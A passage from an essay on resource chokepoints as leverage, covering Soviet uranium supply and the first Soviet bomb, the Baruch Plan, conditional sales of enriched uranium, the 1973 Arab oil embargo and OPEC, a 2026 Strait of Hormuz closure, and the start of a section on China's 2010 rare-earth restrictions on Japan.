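The Soviet government ordered uranium mining on 27 November 1942, according to Medvedev (2015), in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. Mining began at Taboshar in Tajikistan, where geologists already knew of a deposit. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, used published Russian records to reconstruct what followed. At first, labourers shovelled ore into small wagons and loaded it onto donkeys and camels. The Central Asian ore averaged 0.07 per cent uranium in 1946, and processing recovered only 56 per cent of the uranium. The region's mining enterprise, Combine No. 6, dug 18,000 tons of ore that year and extracted 7 tons of uranium, as much as about 13 tons of the best Congo ore contained.

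The Soviet Union also obtained some Congo uranium. Germany had seized about 1,200 tons of partly processed material from Belgium during the war, and American troops recaptured about 1,100 tons of it in April 1945. A Soviet team that included the physicist Isaak Kikoin found about 100 tons of oxide made from Congo ore in Germany. Soviet scientists later estimated that uranium captured around the end of the war had saved them at least a year.

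Most of the rest came from Eastern Europe. In 1946 the Soviet Union obtained 100.8 tons of uranium, 62 of them from abroad, and until 1950 its imports were sometimes three or four times its own output. Ore from Jáchymov and East Germany contained about 0.15 per cent uranium, which was poor compared with Congolese ore but twice as rich as ore from Central Asia.

The Red Army occupied Jáchymov in 1945, and on 23 November the Czechoslovak government signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, suggests that Soviet negotiators modelled the treaty on the Belgian agreement, which their spies had probably reported. Like the Belgians, the Czechoslovaks got a price that covered costs and a normal profit. Zeman also argues that the ore helped persuade Stalin to bind Czechoslovakia more closely to the Soviet Union. The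 communists had other reasons for taking power in 1948, but uranium gave Moscow one more reason to want a government it could rely on.

The largest deposits were just across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet occupation zone, where nobody had expected them. A CIA estimate of 1 July 1949, held by the National Security Archive, put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, with over 80 per cent of it coming from mines outside the Soviet Union. The CIA also expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year. Wismut, the Soviet company that worked them, went on mining in East Germany until 1990 and produced some 230,000 tons.

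The Soviet government shifted much of the extra cost onto its workers through forced labour and unsafe mines. At Jáchymov, 3,563 of the 7,966 employees in 1948 were German prisoners of war. Convicts followed, numbering 3,980 by January 1950, and two-fifths of them were political prisoners. Labour-camp inmates helped build the Central Asian mines. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Historical Development*, Wismut used prisoners, conscripts and "volunteers". Dry drilling filled the tunnels with dust, and radon, a radioactive gas, built up because there was no artificial ventilation.

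Uranium soon stopped being scarce. In January 1947, Soviet geologists estimated their country's reserves at about 1,400 tons. They then began mounting radiation detectors on trains, aircraft and helicopters, and by the mid-1960s the estimate had reached 265,000 tons. In the United States, guaranteed government prices set off a prospecting boom in Colorado, Utah and New Mexico, and by the late 1950s the government was trying to cut its purchases.

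### Ore, knowledge and industry

The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. Groves had predicted it would take twenty years, and Truman thought it would never happen. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces Groves's figure to conversations with American manufacturers in 1945. A DuPont official told Groves that even with complete blueprints the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". The president of Westinghouse estimated at least three years for an electromagnetic separation plant, and a vice-president of Union Carbide at least ten for a gaseous diffusion plant. The president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, thought the Soviet Union could build a similar plant in four or five years if it already had the basic plans. The Soviet Union did have the plans, and it chose plutonium and tested a bomb after four years.

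The CIA's forecasts depended more on ore. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their projections became "more precise but less accurate". The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and judged that the Soviet Union's lack of rich ore cancelled out whatever it had gained from German scientists and spying.

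The analysts held to this view even when a good source contradicted it. From late 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, soon at a rate of 30 tons a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear programmes, to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, less than four years' supply at that rate, so they concluded that the programme must be in trouble.

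*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) attributes the mistake more to how American intelligence was organised than to confidence in the monopoly. The United States had broken up the wartime intelligence unit that correctly judged Germany's bomb project, and was slow to rebuild it because officials thought they had years to spare.

Espionage gave the Soviet Union a working design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, passed on detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a near copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without spying the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1951 or 1952. The Soviets also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they started. The American government published a general account of the methods in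 August 1945.

Having a bomb design did not remove the Soviet programme's need for uranium. It needed about 200 tons of metal in 1946 and 1947, three-quarters of it for its first two reactors. The small experimental reactor started up in December 1946, but by the end of that year domestic mines had supplied less than half of the uranium it needed. The plutonium-producing reactor started up only in June 1948. Engineers also had to learn to make uranium metal and graphite pure enough for a reactor, and more ore would not have solved that problem. The ore shortage probably delayed the bomb by about a year, and espionage saved two or three years. Both figures are rough, but the ore delay is unlikely to have been much longer, because the United States took three years from its all-out effort in 1942 to its first test, and the Soviet Union, which was poorer and had much of its industry in ruins,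 took four.

The delay was short because ore was a small part of the cost of building a bomb. The Trust's whole fund was $25 million, while the Manhattan Project had spent $1,493 million by the end of March 1945. If the ore bought with that fund had cost ten times as much, the total would have risen by only 15 per cent. The Soviet Union did pay far more for its ore, and in April 1947 nearly a quarter of the staff in its atomic programme worked for Combine No. 6, a mining enterprise. But the expense of ore was not going to deter a state prepared to build everything else a bomb requires.

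### What the four years bought

The phrase "atomic diplomacy" comes from the historian Gar Alperovitz, who argued in 1965 that Truman's government used the bomb to make the Soviet Union more compliant in Europe. Some of the evidence is strong. Truman put off the Potsdam conference until the first test was due. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, called the bomb a "master card" in his diary. In August 1945, soon after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union agreed to postpone an election in Bulgaria that Britain and the United States considered unfair. That month Stalin also dropped a plan to land troops on the Japanese island of Hokkaido after Truman objected.

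The pressure did not work for long. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September expecting the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing on Romania or Bulgaria. In December Byrnes went to Moscow and agreed to recognise both governments if they added a few token ministers from other parties. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin while the United States still had its monopoly.

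American policy did not provoke all of this. In a paper written before the Potsdam conference and since published by the State Department, American officials complained that Moscow had already signed treaties with Poland, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia and was acting alone in Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary. Soviet control of Eastern Europe was therefore tightening before Stalin had seen what the bomb could do, and the monopoly did not reverse it.

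The threat was also less frightening than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and Stalin could reasonably doubt that Truman would drop them on a recent ally over the government of Bulgaria. He valued friendly governments on his western border more than anything such a doubtful threat put at risk. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Stalin more careful about starting a war but more stubborn in negotiations, since any concession might look like fear. There is little sign that Stalin was planning to attack Western Europe, though the monopoly may well have prevented an attack.

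Ore affected relations between allies more directly. A 1946 agreement entitled Britain to about half of the Congo's output, which was more than it could yet use, while the United States was running short. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have all of it for two years and gave up its wartime right to veto the use of the bomb. In return it got technical information that American law had cut off, though less than it had hoped for. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

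The United States responded to the end of its monopoly with an arms build-up. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet test also helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for much higher military spending.

### The Baruch Plan

For a few months in 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant able to make bomb material. Inspectors alone would struggle to tell a peaceful mine from a military one. If the authority alone were allowed to mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

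Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The system would take effect in stages, starting with a survey of the world's ore, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union proposed that all countries first ban and destroy their bombs, then discuss how to enforce the ban. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan lapsed.

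The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than Baruch's attack on the veto, which got most of the attention. The Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its mines, revealing how little ore it had, while the United States kept its weapons and the knowledge of how to make more. Time's *The Atomic Age Sanctity Security* reported that Groves told the Senate inspectors would have to "nose into everyone's business throughout the world". He also told the Senate that the United States should go on making bombs until an international policy worked.

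Czechoslovakia's uranium mines were already politically sensitive by January 1946. That month its foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that he hoped none of the country's uranium would go into weapons. His prime minister sent him an alarmed telegram, because Czechoslovakia had already promised the ore to Moscow in the secret treaty.

More generous terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had made the bomb his first priority in August 1945 and would hardly have accepted international ownership of Soviet mines on any timetable. The American side had also been reluctant, and by 1946 it was late to begin. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected the idea of telling the world about the project in order to reach an international agreement, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944).

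### Enriched uranium, with conditions

Enrichment remained a chokepoint after ore became plentiful. Most power reactors need uranium enriched from its natural 0.7 per cent uranium-235 to 3 or 4 per cent. The American plants did this by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly more easily. The plants were enormously expensive and used as much electricity as large cities. The United States had built three of them for weapons, and as its military needs fell in the 1960s it could sell the spare capacity cheaply.

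Eisenhower announced the new policy, Atoms for Peace, in December 1953. Under a 1954 law, the United States signed agreements with dozens of countries to supply reactors, training and fuel. Each buyer promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and accepted safeguards, which meant accounting for all the material and admitting inspectors. American officials did the inspections at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later took over under many of the agreements. Some people now propose treating AI chips the same way. American firms sold reactors that ran only on enriched fuel, so each sale created decades of demand for that fuel. By the early 1970s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium used outside the communist countries.

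Britain, France and Canada avoided this dependence from the start by developing reactors that ran on natural uranium. France also built its own enrichment plant for weapons in the 1960s, after the United States had refused to help. Other countries kept buying American fuel because it was cheap and reliable and the conditions were mild. They had to let inspectors check that fuel, but not all their other nuclear activities.

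The United States then damaged its own position. Orders for reactors were rising fast, and the Nixon administration wanted private companies rather than the government to build the next enrichment plant. Nobody had built one by the summer of 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission found that it had promised all its capacity and stopped signing contracts. This left some 45 foreign reactors with only conditional promises of fuel. The United States had not intended this as pressure, but buyers could no longer count on American fuel.

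Other suppliers were already emerging. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to build enrichment plants through a joint company, Urenco. Its centrifuges spun the gas at high speed and needed only a small fraction of the electricity that the American plants used. France founded Eurodif with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden in 1973, and its plant began production in 1979. The Soviet Union started selling enrichment to Western Europe in the early 1970s because, according to Ichikawa, détente had reduced military demand and freed capacity for export. By the mid-1980s the United States, once the only supplier, held roughly half of the market.

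The United States attached stricter conditions to its nuclear exports as its share of the market fell. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, which ran on natural uranium and so did not depend on American enrichment. In 1978 Congress required new and existing customers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not only on what the United States supplied. India refused, so the United States stopped supplying its power station at Tarapur, and in 1982 France agreed to provide the fuel instead. South Africa, which lost its American supply in the 1970s, enriched uranium itself and later built six bombs.

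Conditional supply still seems to have achieved more than the attempt to corner the ore. For about twenty years it got inspectors into reactors in dozens of countries, and the inspections outlasted the American monopoly, partly because other suppliers came to demand them too. It also gave the United States something to withhold. In 1976, after the United States threatened to cut off nuclear cooperation and reactor loans, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. South Korea also depended on American troops, so fuel and finance were only part of the reason.

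The statistical evidence is mixed. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found in 2009 that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, because the help gave them knowledge and trained staff. Nicholas Miller found in 2014 that countries that depended heavily on the United States had rarely started such programmes since the late 1970s, when it made its threat of sanctions credible. The two findings may both be right, since a country that receives civilian help can build a bomb more easily but also has more to lose from sanctions if it depends on the supplier.

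The United States also asked for much less when it sold fuel than when it bought up ore. Japan and West Germany could keep their reactors running by accepting inspectors, and both had American protection in place of a bomb. The Soviet Union had no such protection, and the ore policy offered it nothing in return for going without a bomb.

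## The 1973 Arab oil embargo and later uses of oil as pressure

In October 1973 Arab governments withheld oil to change Western policy towards Israel. They had tried this twice before and failed. In 1956 Saudi Arabia stopped selling to Britain and France after they attacked Egypt, but it did not cut production. The closure of the Suez Canal and the bombing of a pipeline station did more harm, taking 2 million barrels a day off the market. Wells elsewhere had more than enough spare capacity to replace that oil, and the price rose by only 25 cents a barrel, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* (2005). In 1967 several Arab states stopped selling to the United States, Britain and West Germany for less than three months, again without cutting output, and all three countries kept receiving Arab oil. By 1973 wells elsewhere no longer had spare capacity.

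### Price, production and embargo

"The oil embargo" has become the name for three separate decisions, which different groups of governments took within a few days of each other.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967. On 16 October the Gulf members of OPEC raised the posted price, which they used to calculate oil companies' taxes, by 70 per cent, from about $3 a barrel to just over $5. The governments had negotiated earlier increases with the companies, but this time they set the price themselves. Iran, which was not an Arab state, joined in the price increase but took no part in the action against Israel's supporters. From January 1974 the posted price was $11.65.

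On 17 October the Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production to 5 per cent below September's level, with another 5 per cent to follow each month. In early November they raised the cut straight to 25 per cent. Arab output that month was 4.4 million barrels a day lower than in September, a loss equal to 7.5 per cent of world production. Iraq refused to join the cuts, and Iran increased its output. The Arab producers began to relax the cuts at the end of December.

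The ministers also recommended stopping all oil sales to Israel's allies. According to the Center for Israel Education's *October 17, 1973*, Libya announced an embargo against the United States on 19 October, the day President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel, and the other Arab exporters followed a day later. The embargo also covered the Netherlands, South Africa, Rhodesia and Portugal, which had let American transport planes refuel in the Azores on their way to Israel. The producers lifted it for the United States in March 1974.

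The political scientist Jeff Colgan (2013) points out that the price increase and the embargo were not formally connected. OPEC attached no political condition to its price, so a country that changed its policy on Israel could hope to escape the embargo but would still have paid $11.65 a barrel.

### What a small shortage does to the price

People can't easily use less oil at short notice. They have to get to work in the cars they own and heat their houses with the boilers they have. At an elasticity of demand of −0.05, a price rise of 1 per cent cuts purchases by only 0.05 per cent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, a shortage multiplies the price by

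**(1 − shortfall)^(1/elasticity)**

If 7 per cent of the oil is missing and the price elasticity of demand is −0.05, the price is multiplied by 0.93 to the power −20, or 4.3. At an elasticity of −0.5, which is more typical of the long run, the multiple is 0.93 to the power −2, so the price rises by only 16 per cent.

| Elasticity of demand | Price multiplier, 5% shortfall | Price multiplier, 7% shortfall |
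|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| −0.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| −0.5 | 1.11 | 1.16 |

The posted price rose by a factor of 3.9. Annual average prices, corrected for inflation, rose by a factor of 3.2, according to BP statistics cited in *Recalling the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago* (Darmstadter, 2013). The 7.5 per cent loss in November and the rise in the posted price imply a price elasticity of demand of about −0.06. That is believable for a few winter months, but the calculation assumes that the cuts caused the whole price increase, which many economists doubt.

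The market was already tight. Net imports had grown from 22 per cent of America's oil in 1965 to 37 per cent in 1973. Nixon's price controls made this worse by giving American producers less reason to drill. In 1974, refiners paid little more than half as much for American crude as for imported crude. Stocks were low, tankers were scarce and winter was coming. Buyers who feared a longer crisis hoarded oil, which added to demand just as supply fell. Oil was also cheap by the standards of the time. Between August 1971 and August 1973, American producer prices for food and animal feed nearly doubled, while the price of crude rose by 10 per cent.

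Darmstadter goes further and calls the evidence for deliberate production cuts "tenuous". World output was 58.5 million barrels a day in 1973 and 58.6 million in 1974, and Saudi output rose. But the cut was deep for only about two months, so it is hard to see in annual averages, as Darmstadter partly concedes in a footnote. Flat output could also mean a shortage, because world production had grown by 9 per cent in 1973. If demand at the old price would have kept growing at close to that rate, supply in 1974 was several per cent too small even after the cuts had ended. Market conditions also do not explain why Arab producers cut output while Iran and Venezuela, which wanted high prices just as much, did not.

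The cuts and the panic probably explain most of the initial jump in price, but not why it stayed high. Adelman (1992) notes in *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981* that from early 1974 the exporters could produce much more than they were selling. They preferred selling less to lowering the price, and OPEC's output fell from 29.7 million barrels a day in 1974 to 26.2 million in 1975.

This was extremely profitable for the exporting countries. A country that cut its output by 25 per cent and sold the rest at 3.9 times the old price earned 2.9 times as much as before. Arab governments therefore faced none of the usual opposition from exporters losing money.

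### Why the embargo leaked

The embargo on named countries added little to the harm done by the production cuts, because buyers could replace one country's oil with another's. A refinery in Rotterdam can run on Nigerian crude about as well as on Saudi crude. If Saudi Arabia won't sell to Rotterdam, its oil can go to Hamburg and Hamburg's Nigerian oil can go to Rotterdam, with little change except longer voyages. Arab oil made up about 7 per cent of American consumption. Under the formula for the cost of a cutoff, losing a supplier of that size raises costs by 2 per cent, even at an elasticity of substitution of 5, which is low for crude oil. The production cuts hurt everyone because buyers could not easily replace oil itself.

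The oil companies obeyed the Arab instructions about where Arab oil could go, because they would otherwise have lost their concessions, but they sent other oil to the places that needed it. The journalist Anthony Sampson describes how they did this in *The Reckoning*, a chapter of his history of the seven largest oil companies. Exxon used a computer system that followed 500 tankers between 65 countries, and its staff worked through nights and weekends to spread the shortage evenly. Shell, which was half Dutch, called its policy "equal misery". It tripled deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, so the Dutch were no shorter of oil than other countries.

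The United States did slightly worse than average. Its imports of Arab oil fell from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 by February 1974, and its total supply fell by 7.4 per cent. It could have bought far more from Iran, but the American oil companies did not dare favour their own country over their other customers. Price controls contributed a good deal to the queues at petrol stations, because stations could not raise prices enough to bring demand down to their supply. By March 1974, waiting in line added an estimated 50 per cent to the cost of petrol for city drivers.

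Britain was on the Arab list of friendly countries and expected its full supply. On 21 October the prime minister, Edward Heath, summoned the heads of BP and Shell to his country house and told them not to cut deliveries to Britain. Both refused. Sir Eric Drake of BP, which was half-owned by the government, said he would obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should get less oil, and Heath dropped the demand.

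Governments that supported the Arab states bore roughly the same share of the shortage as those that didn't, and paid the same price for oil, so a government had little to gain by giving in. This was a bigger weakness in the Arab plan than the leaks to the Netherlands.

The small number of companies also helped the producers. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who analysed the episode for the US Senate, pointed out that Saudi Arabia had only four companies to supervise. If a hundred firms had been buying its oil and shipping it in independently owned tankers, Saudi Arabia would have struggled to keep that oil from reaching the United States.

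### What the producers asked for

In public, the Arab ministers said they would keep cutting production until Israel had left all the territory it occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians had regained their "legitimate rights". Only Israel could meet these demands, and only the United States had much influence over Israel, so the producers asked other importers to press both countries. They apparently told Japan, for instance, to break off diplomatic and economic relations with Israel, give the Arabs military help and lobby Washington.

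Licklider (1988), in *The Power of Oil*, compared how five governments responded to Arab oil pressure. Of the industrial countries, Canada was the least dependent on Middle Eastern oil and Japan the most. The Arab states embargoed the Netherlands, officially treated Britain as a friend and made the United States their main target. Licklider traced each country's policy from 1967 to 1982 through published sources and interviews with officials.

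The Dutch had supported Israel more openly than any other member of the European Community, and cabinet ministers had attended rallies for it. When the embargo began, the Dutch government asked its partners to share oil, and they refused. On 6 November the Community issued a statement that called on Israel to end its "territorial occupation" and recognised Palestinian rights without specifying them. The Dutch signed it, but their foreign minister had recommended almost the same position in 1972, so this was less of a surrender than it looked. The producers then spared the rest of the Community the December cut while keeping the Dutch under embargo, and the Dutch offered nothing more. They got help from their neighbours partly by threatening to stop exporting natural gas to them.

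Japan got 71 per cent of its energy from imported oil in 1970, and its public came close to panic. On 6 November the government issued a statement much like the European one. The Saudis and Kuwaitis were not satisfied, so on 22 November Japan called for Israel to withdraw from all the occupied territory and said it might have to "reconsider" its relations with Israel. Its ministers toured the Middle East promising aid worth up to $3.3 billion. The producers declared Japan a friendly country on Christmas Day, although it had kept its embassy in Israel and continued to trade with the country. Japan seems never to have paid much of the aid.

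The United States went on arming Israel. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger also negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from part of Sinai, which Egypt and Israel agreed to in January 1974. The producers had already reduced their demands in December 1973, when they said they would accept a timetable for Israeli withdrawal, guaranteed by Washington, instead of the withdrawal itself. They lifted the embargo in March without getting the timetable. According to a U.S. State Department history, the prospect of a settlement between Israel and Syria was enough to persuade them.

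Licklider concludes that the effect on policy towards Israel was small or negligible in all five countries he studied. He thinks the only change that may have gone beyond words was European governments' refusal to let American planes use their bases to supply Israel. Dependence on Arab oil also does not reliably predict which countries changed their positions. Canada, which needed Arab oil least, quickly shifted its position at the United Nations, though it may already have decided to.

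His explanation is political. No prominent politician in any of the five countries changed position, and no major party attacked its government for bringing on the crisis by supporting Israel. Business groups in all five countries lobbied for a more pro-Arab policy but got little, even in Japan. The threat also gave governments a reason to stand firm, because voters dislike seeing their country give in to foreigners. In American polls, sympathy for Israel rose during the embargo and fell after it.

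Other scholars thought the oil weapon had worked. Klaus Knorr counted the events of 1973 among only four successful cases of economic coercion, though he was sceptical about the embargo's part in them. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1974 that the cuts had an enormous impact on Western Europe. The best evidence for this view is that the United States had been content to let the dispute rest before the war, but Kissinger spent much of his remaining time in office on it afterwards. Licklider replies that Kissinger was more afraid of a clash with the Soviet Union and was already working on a ceasefire when he heard about the embargo.

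Both fears could have mattered. Officials also have a reason to tell an interviewer that they never gave in to a threat, so Licklider may underestimate the effect somewhat. The embargo probably made Washington hurry, but the producers had asked for a complete Israeli withdrawal and settled for withdrawal from part of Sinai and a promise of talks.

Over the following years, all five governments did become more sympathetic to the Palestinians in their statements. Licklider attributes this mainly to money, since Arab states had become some of the world's best customers and nobody wanted to offend them. If that is right, the price increase, which came with no demands, created more goodwill than the embargo did.

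The producers may not have expected much from the embargo either. Saudi Arabia was the last country to join, and Oil & Gas Journal argues that Arab governments imposed embargoes largely to calm public anger at home and protect their oil installations from sabotage. That would explain why they accepted so little, although the November production cuts were larger than a symbolic gesture required.

### How the importers adapted

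In November 1974, sixteen industrial countries agreed to set up the International Energy Agency, or IEA. Its members promised to keep emergency stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net imports and later 90, and to share oil if supplies to the group fell by 7 per cent or more. These stocks usually last longer than 60 or 90 days, because an embargo rarely stops all imports. A country that loses a quarter of its imports can replace them from a 90-day stock for about a year. Congress authorised the American stockpile, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, in 1975. By 2013 the reserve held about 700 million barrels.

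Some of the countermeasures did not work. In November 1973 Nixon launched Project Independence, which was supposed to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980 but came nowhere near doing so. Congress later created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to turn coal into millions of barrels of oil, but it soon closed. Exxon spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to extract oil from shale in Colorado and failed.

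Efficiency mattered more, as cars, household appliances and power stations all came to use less energy, mostly because people replaced old equipment. At an elasticity of −0.5, tripling the price eventually cuts consumption to 42 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. Economic growth hid much of that effect in the 1970s. Exporters could therefore profit greatly from raising the price for a few years, but the longer they kept it high, the less oil they could sell.

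New oil came from Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea. Fortune (2023) credits the high prices with sending drillers to new places. Adelman denies that the price rise was the cause, and companies had found the largest Alaskan field and the first big North Sea fields before the embargo. But high prices made it much easier to pay for expensive platforms in rough seas, and the crisis helped the Alaskan pipeline overcome environmental opposition.

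A second shock came before these changes had gone far. Strikes during the Iranian revolution cut production by 4.8 million barrels a day between October 1978 and January 1979, about 7 per cent of world output. Other producers made up a third of the loss, yet the real price doubled by 1980. Nobody had cut off oil to win a concession, but the market was as sensitive to a shortage as it had been in 1973.

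World oil consumption declined in the early 1980s while output outside OPEC kept growing. Saudi Arabia tried almost alone to hold the price up, cutting its production by three-quarters between 1981 and 1985. In 1986 it gave up and began pumping more, and the price fell from $27 a barrel to a low of $12. OPEC's share of world oil production fell from 51 per cent in 1973 to below 30 per cent in 1985.

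Importers took about twelve years to undo most of what the exporters had gained. Spare capacity could replace lost oil much faster. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the market lost nearly 9 per cent of world production and the price doubled within a few months. Saudi Arabia had idle wells this time, and by November world output was back to its earlier level.

Arab governments have not repeated the embargo. In 2002 Iraq and Iran called on Islamic countries to stop exporting oil after Israeli troops entered the Jenin refugee camp, but the large Arab exporters were unwilling. The United States has used oil embargoes more often than anyone else, against countries including South Africa, Serbia, Haiti, Libya and Iraq.

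### How far OPEC acts as a cartel

OPEC's reputation for controlling the oil price dates from the 1970s. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to produce less so they can all charge more. Each member is tempted to cheat, since it can sell extra barrels at the high price while the others hold back. An agreement to cut production is therefore weak evidence that members are actually cutting it.

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan tested whether OPEC changes how much oil its members produce. If it were a working cartel, members should restrain output after joining, keep to their quotas, adjust production when quotas change, and use up their reserves more slowly than similar countries outside the group. Colgan found little or no evidence of any of this. He argues that members keep OPEC going because other governments treat them as more important for belonging to it, and that this works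 only as long as people believe in OPEC's power.

The tests concern OPEC as an organisation, so they leave open whether Saudi Arabia can move the price by itself. Its enormous cuts in the early 1980s suggest that it could for a while, at great cost. The tests are also less relevant to 1973, because OPEC did not set quotas until 1982. To raise prices in the winter of 1973–74, several governments only had to refuse to sell cheaply, because the market had no spare oil. Once there was spare oil again, the members could not share the production cuts needed to hold it back, and Saudi Arabia made most of them.

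### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before 2026 about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through it, roughly a fifth of what the world used, and most of it went to Asia. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran effectively closed the strait.

By June the disruption had altered trade routes and drained stocks, and the IEA had sharply lowered its demand forecast (Schuler, 2026, *Hormuz Crisis Leaves Lasting Mark on Oil Markets as Demand Slumps*). Shipping began to recover in early July, but then the fighting resumed. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel in July and again on 9 September, when Iran and the United States were both attacking tankers (Somasekhar, 2026, *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel*). By November Gulf exports had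 recovered to more than 80 per cent of their pre-war level. Brent closed at $95.43 on 2 December (AsiaOne, 2026, *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns*).

The elasticity formula breaks down for a complete closure. At an elasticity of −0.05, losing a fifth of the world's oil would multiply the price by 87, and long before that people would stop driving and factories would shut. The formula is more useful for the smaller gap that remained in November. If exports were 20 per cent below normal, the world was missing about 4 million barrels a day, or 4 per cent of its consumption. At −0.05 that would more than double the price. Brent was actually about 40 per cent above its 2025 average of just under $70, which implies an elasticity of around −0.13 after buyers had nine months to adjust. Traders were also expecting a surplus in 2027, so this rough figure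 may exaggerate how much demand had adapted.

The defences that importers had built since 1974 gave them some of that time. Emergency stocks, new routes and exports from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates softened the shock, as Gokulan (2026) described in *IEA warns Strait of Hormuz crisis raises global oil supply risks*. Both countries have pipelines to ports outside the strait, but the pipelines can carry only part of the oil that normally passes through it. In August the IEA warned that renewed fighting had drained stocks further, according to gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026).

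China, the largest importer, cut its purchases and its refinery output. A think tank belonging to the state oil company CNOOC expects imports to recover in 2027 but stay below the 2025 record, and suggests that Chinese oil demand may already have peaked. Exporters are adapting too. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) reports that the consultant Amrita Sen expects the Saudi and Abu Dhabi state companies to store more oil near their customers.

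Iran had gained little from this by December. On 1 December President Trump said Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Tehran, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). Iran was still trying to control which routes ships could use. When five tankers hit mines within two days, its Revolutionary Guards said ships had broken Iranian rules and warned others against doing the same. Iran also threatened to attack oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked its energy industry, which may have prevented some strikes.

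Iran pumps less than 5 per cent of the world's oil, and other producers could have replaced much of it if Iran had only stopped its own sales. Closing the strait blocked several times as much of its neighbours' oil. This resembled the Arab production cuts of 1973 more than the embargo, because the oil could not reach any buyer by another route and the price rose for everyone. The United States buys little oil from the Gulf, so the physical shortage mainly affected Asian countries, including China, Iran's biggest customer.

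The Arab producers owned the oil they withheld, which gave them advantages that Iran lacks. They could cut supply by closing valves on their own territory, and they earned more from the oil they still sold. Iran has to keep laying mines and attacking ships to block the Strait of Hormuz, which exposes its forces to attack, and its own exports leave through the same strait. It can do a great deal of damage quickly with cheap weapons, but its neighbours still have their oil, and each pipeline they build to another coast reduces the amount Iran can stop.

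## China's 2010 rare-earth restrictions on Japan

In 2010 China controlled rare earths more tightly than the Arab producers had ever controlled oil. It mined about 95 per cent of the world's supply and needed no partners to restrict exports. Japan, its biggest customer, bought between 50 and 60 per cent of China's exports and had no other large supplier. During a dispute between the two countries over a fishing boat that September, Japanese companies reported that Chinese customs had stopped their rare-earth shipments.

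### From ore to magnet

The rare earths are 17 metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. Most are not rare. Cerium, which manufacturers use to polish glass, is about as common in the earth's crust as copper. Motors, wind turbines and missile guidance systems need the strongest permanent magnets, which contain neodymium. Cerium and neodymium are "light" rare earths. "Heavy" ones such as dysprosium and terbium are scarcer. Adding a small amount of either lets a neodymium magnet keep its strength in a hot motor.

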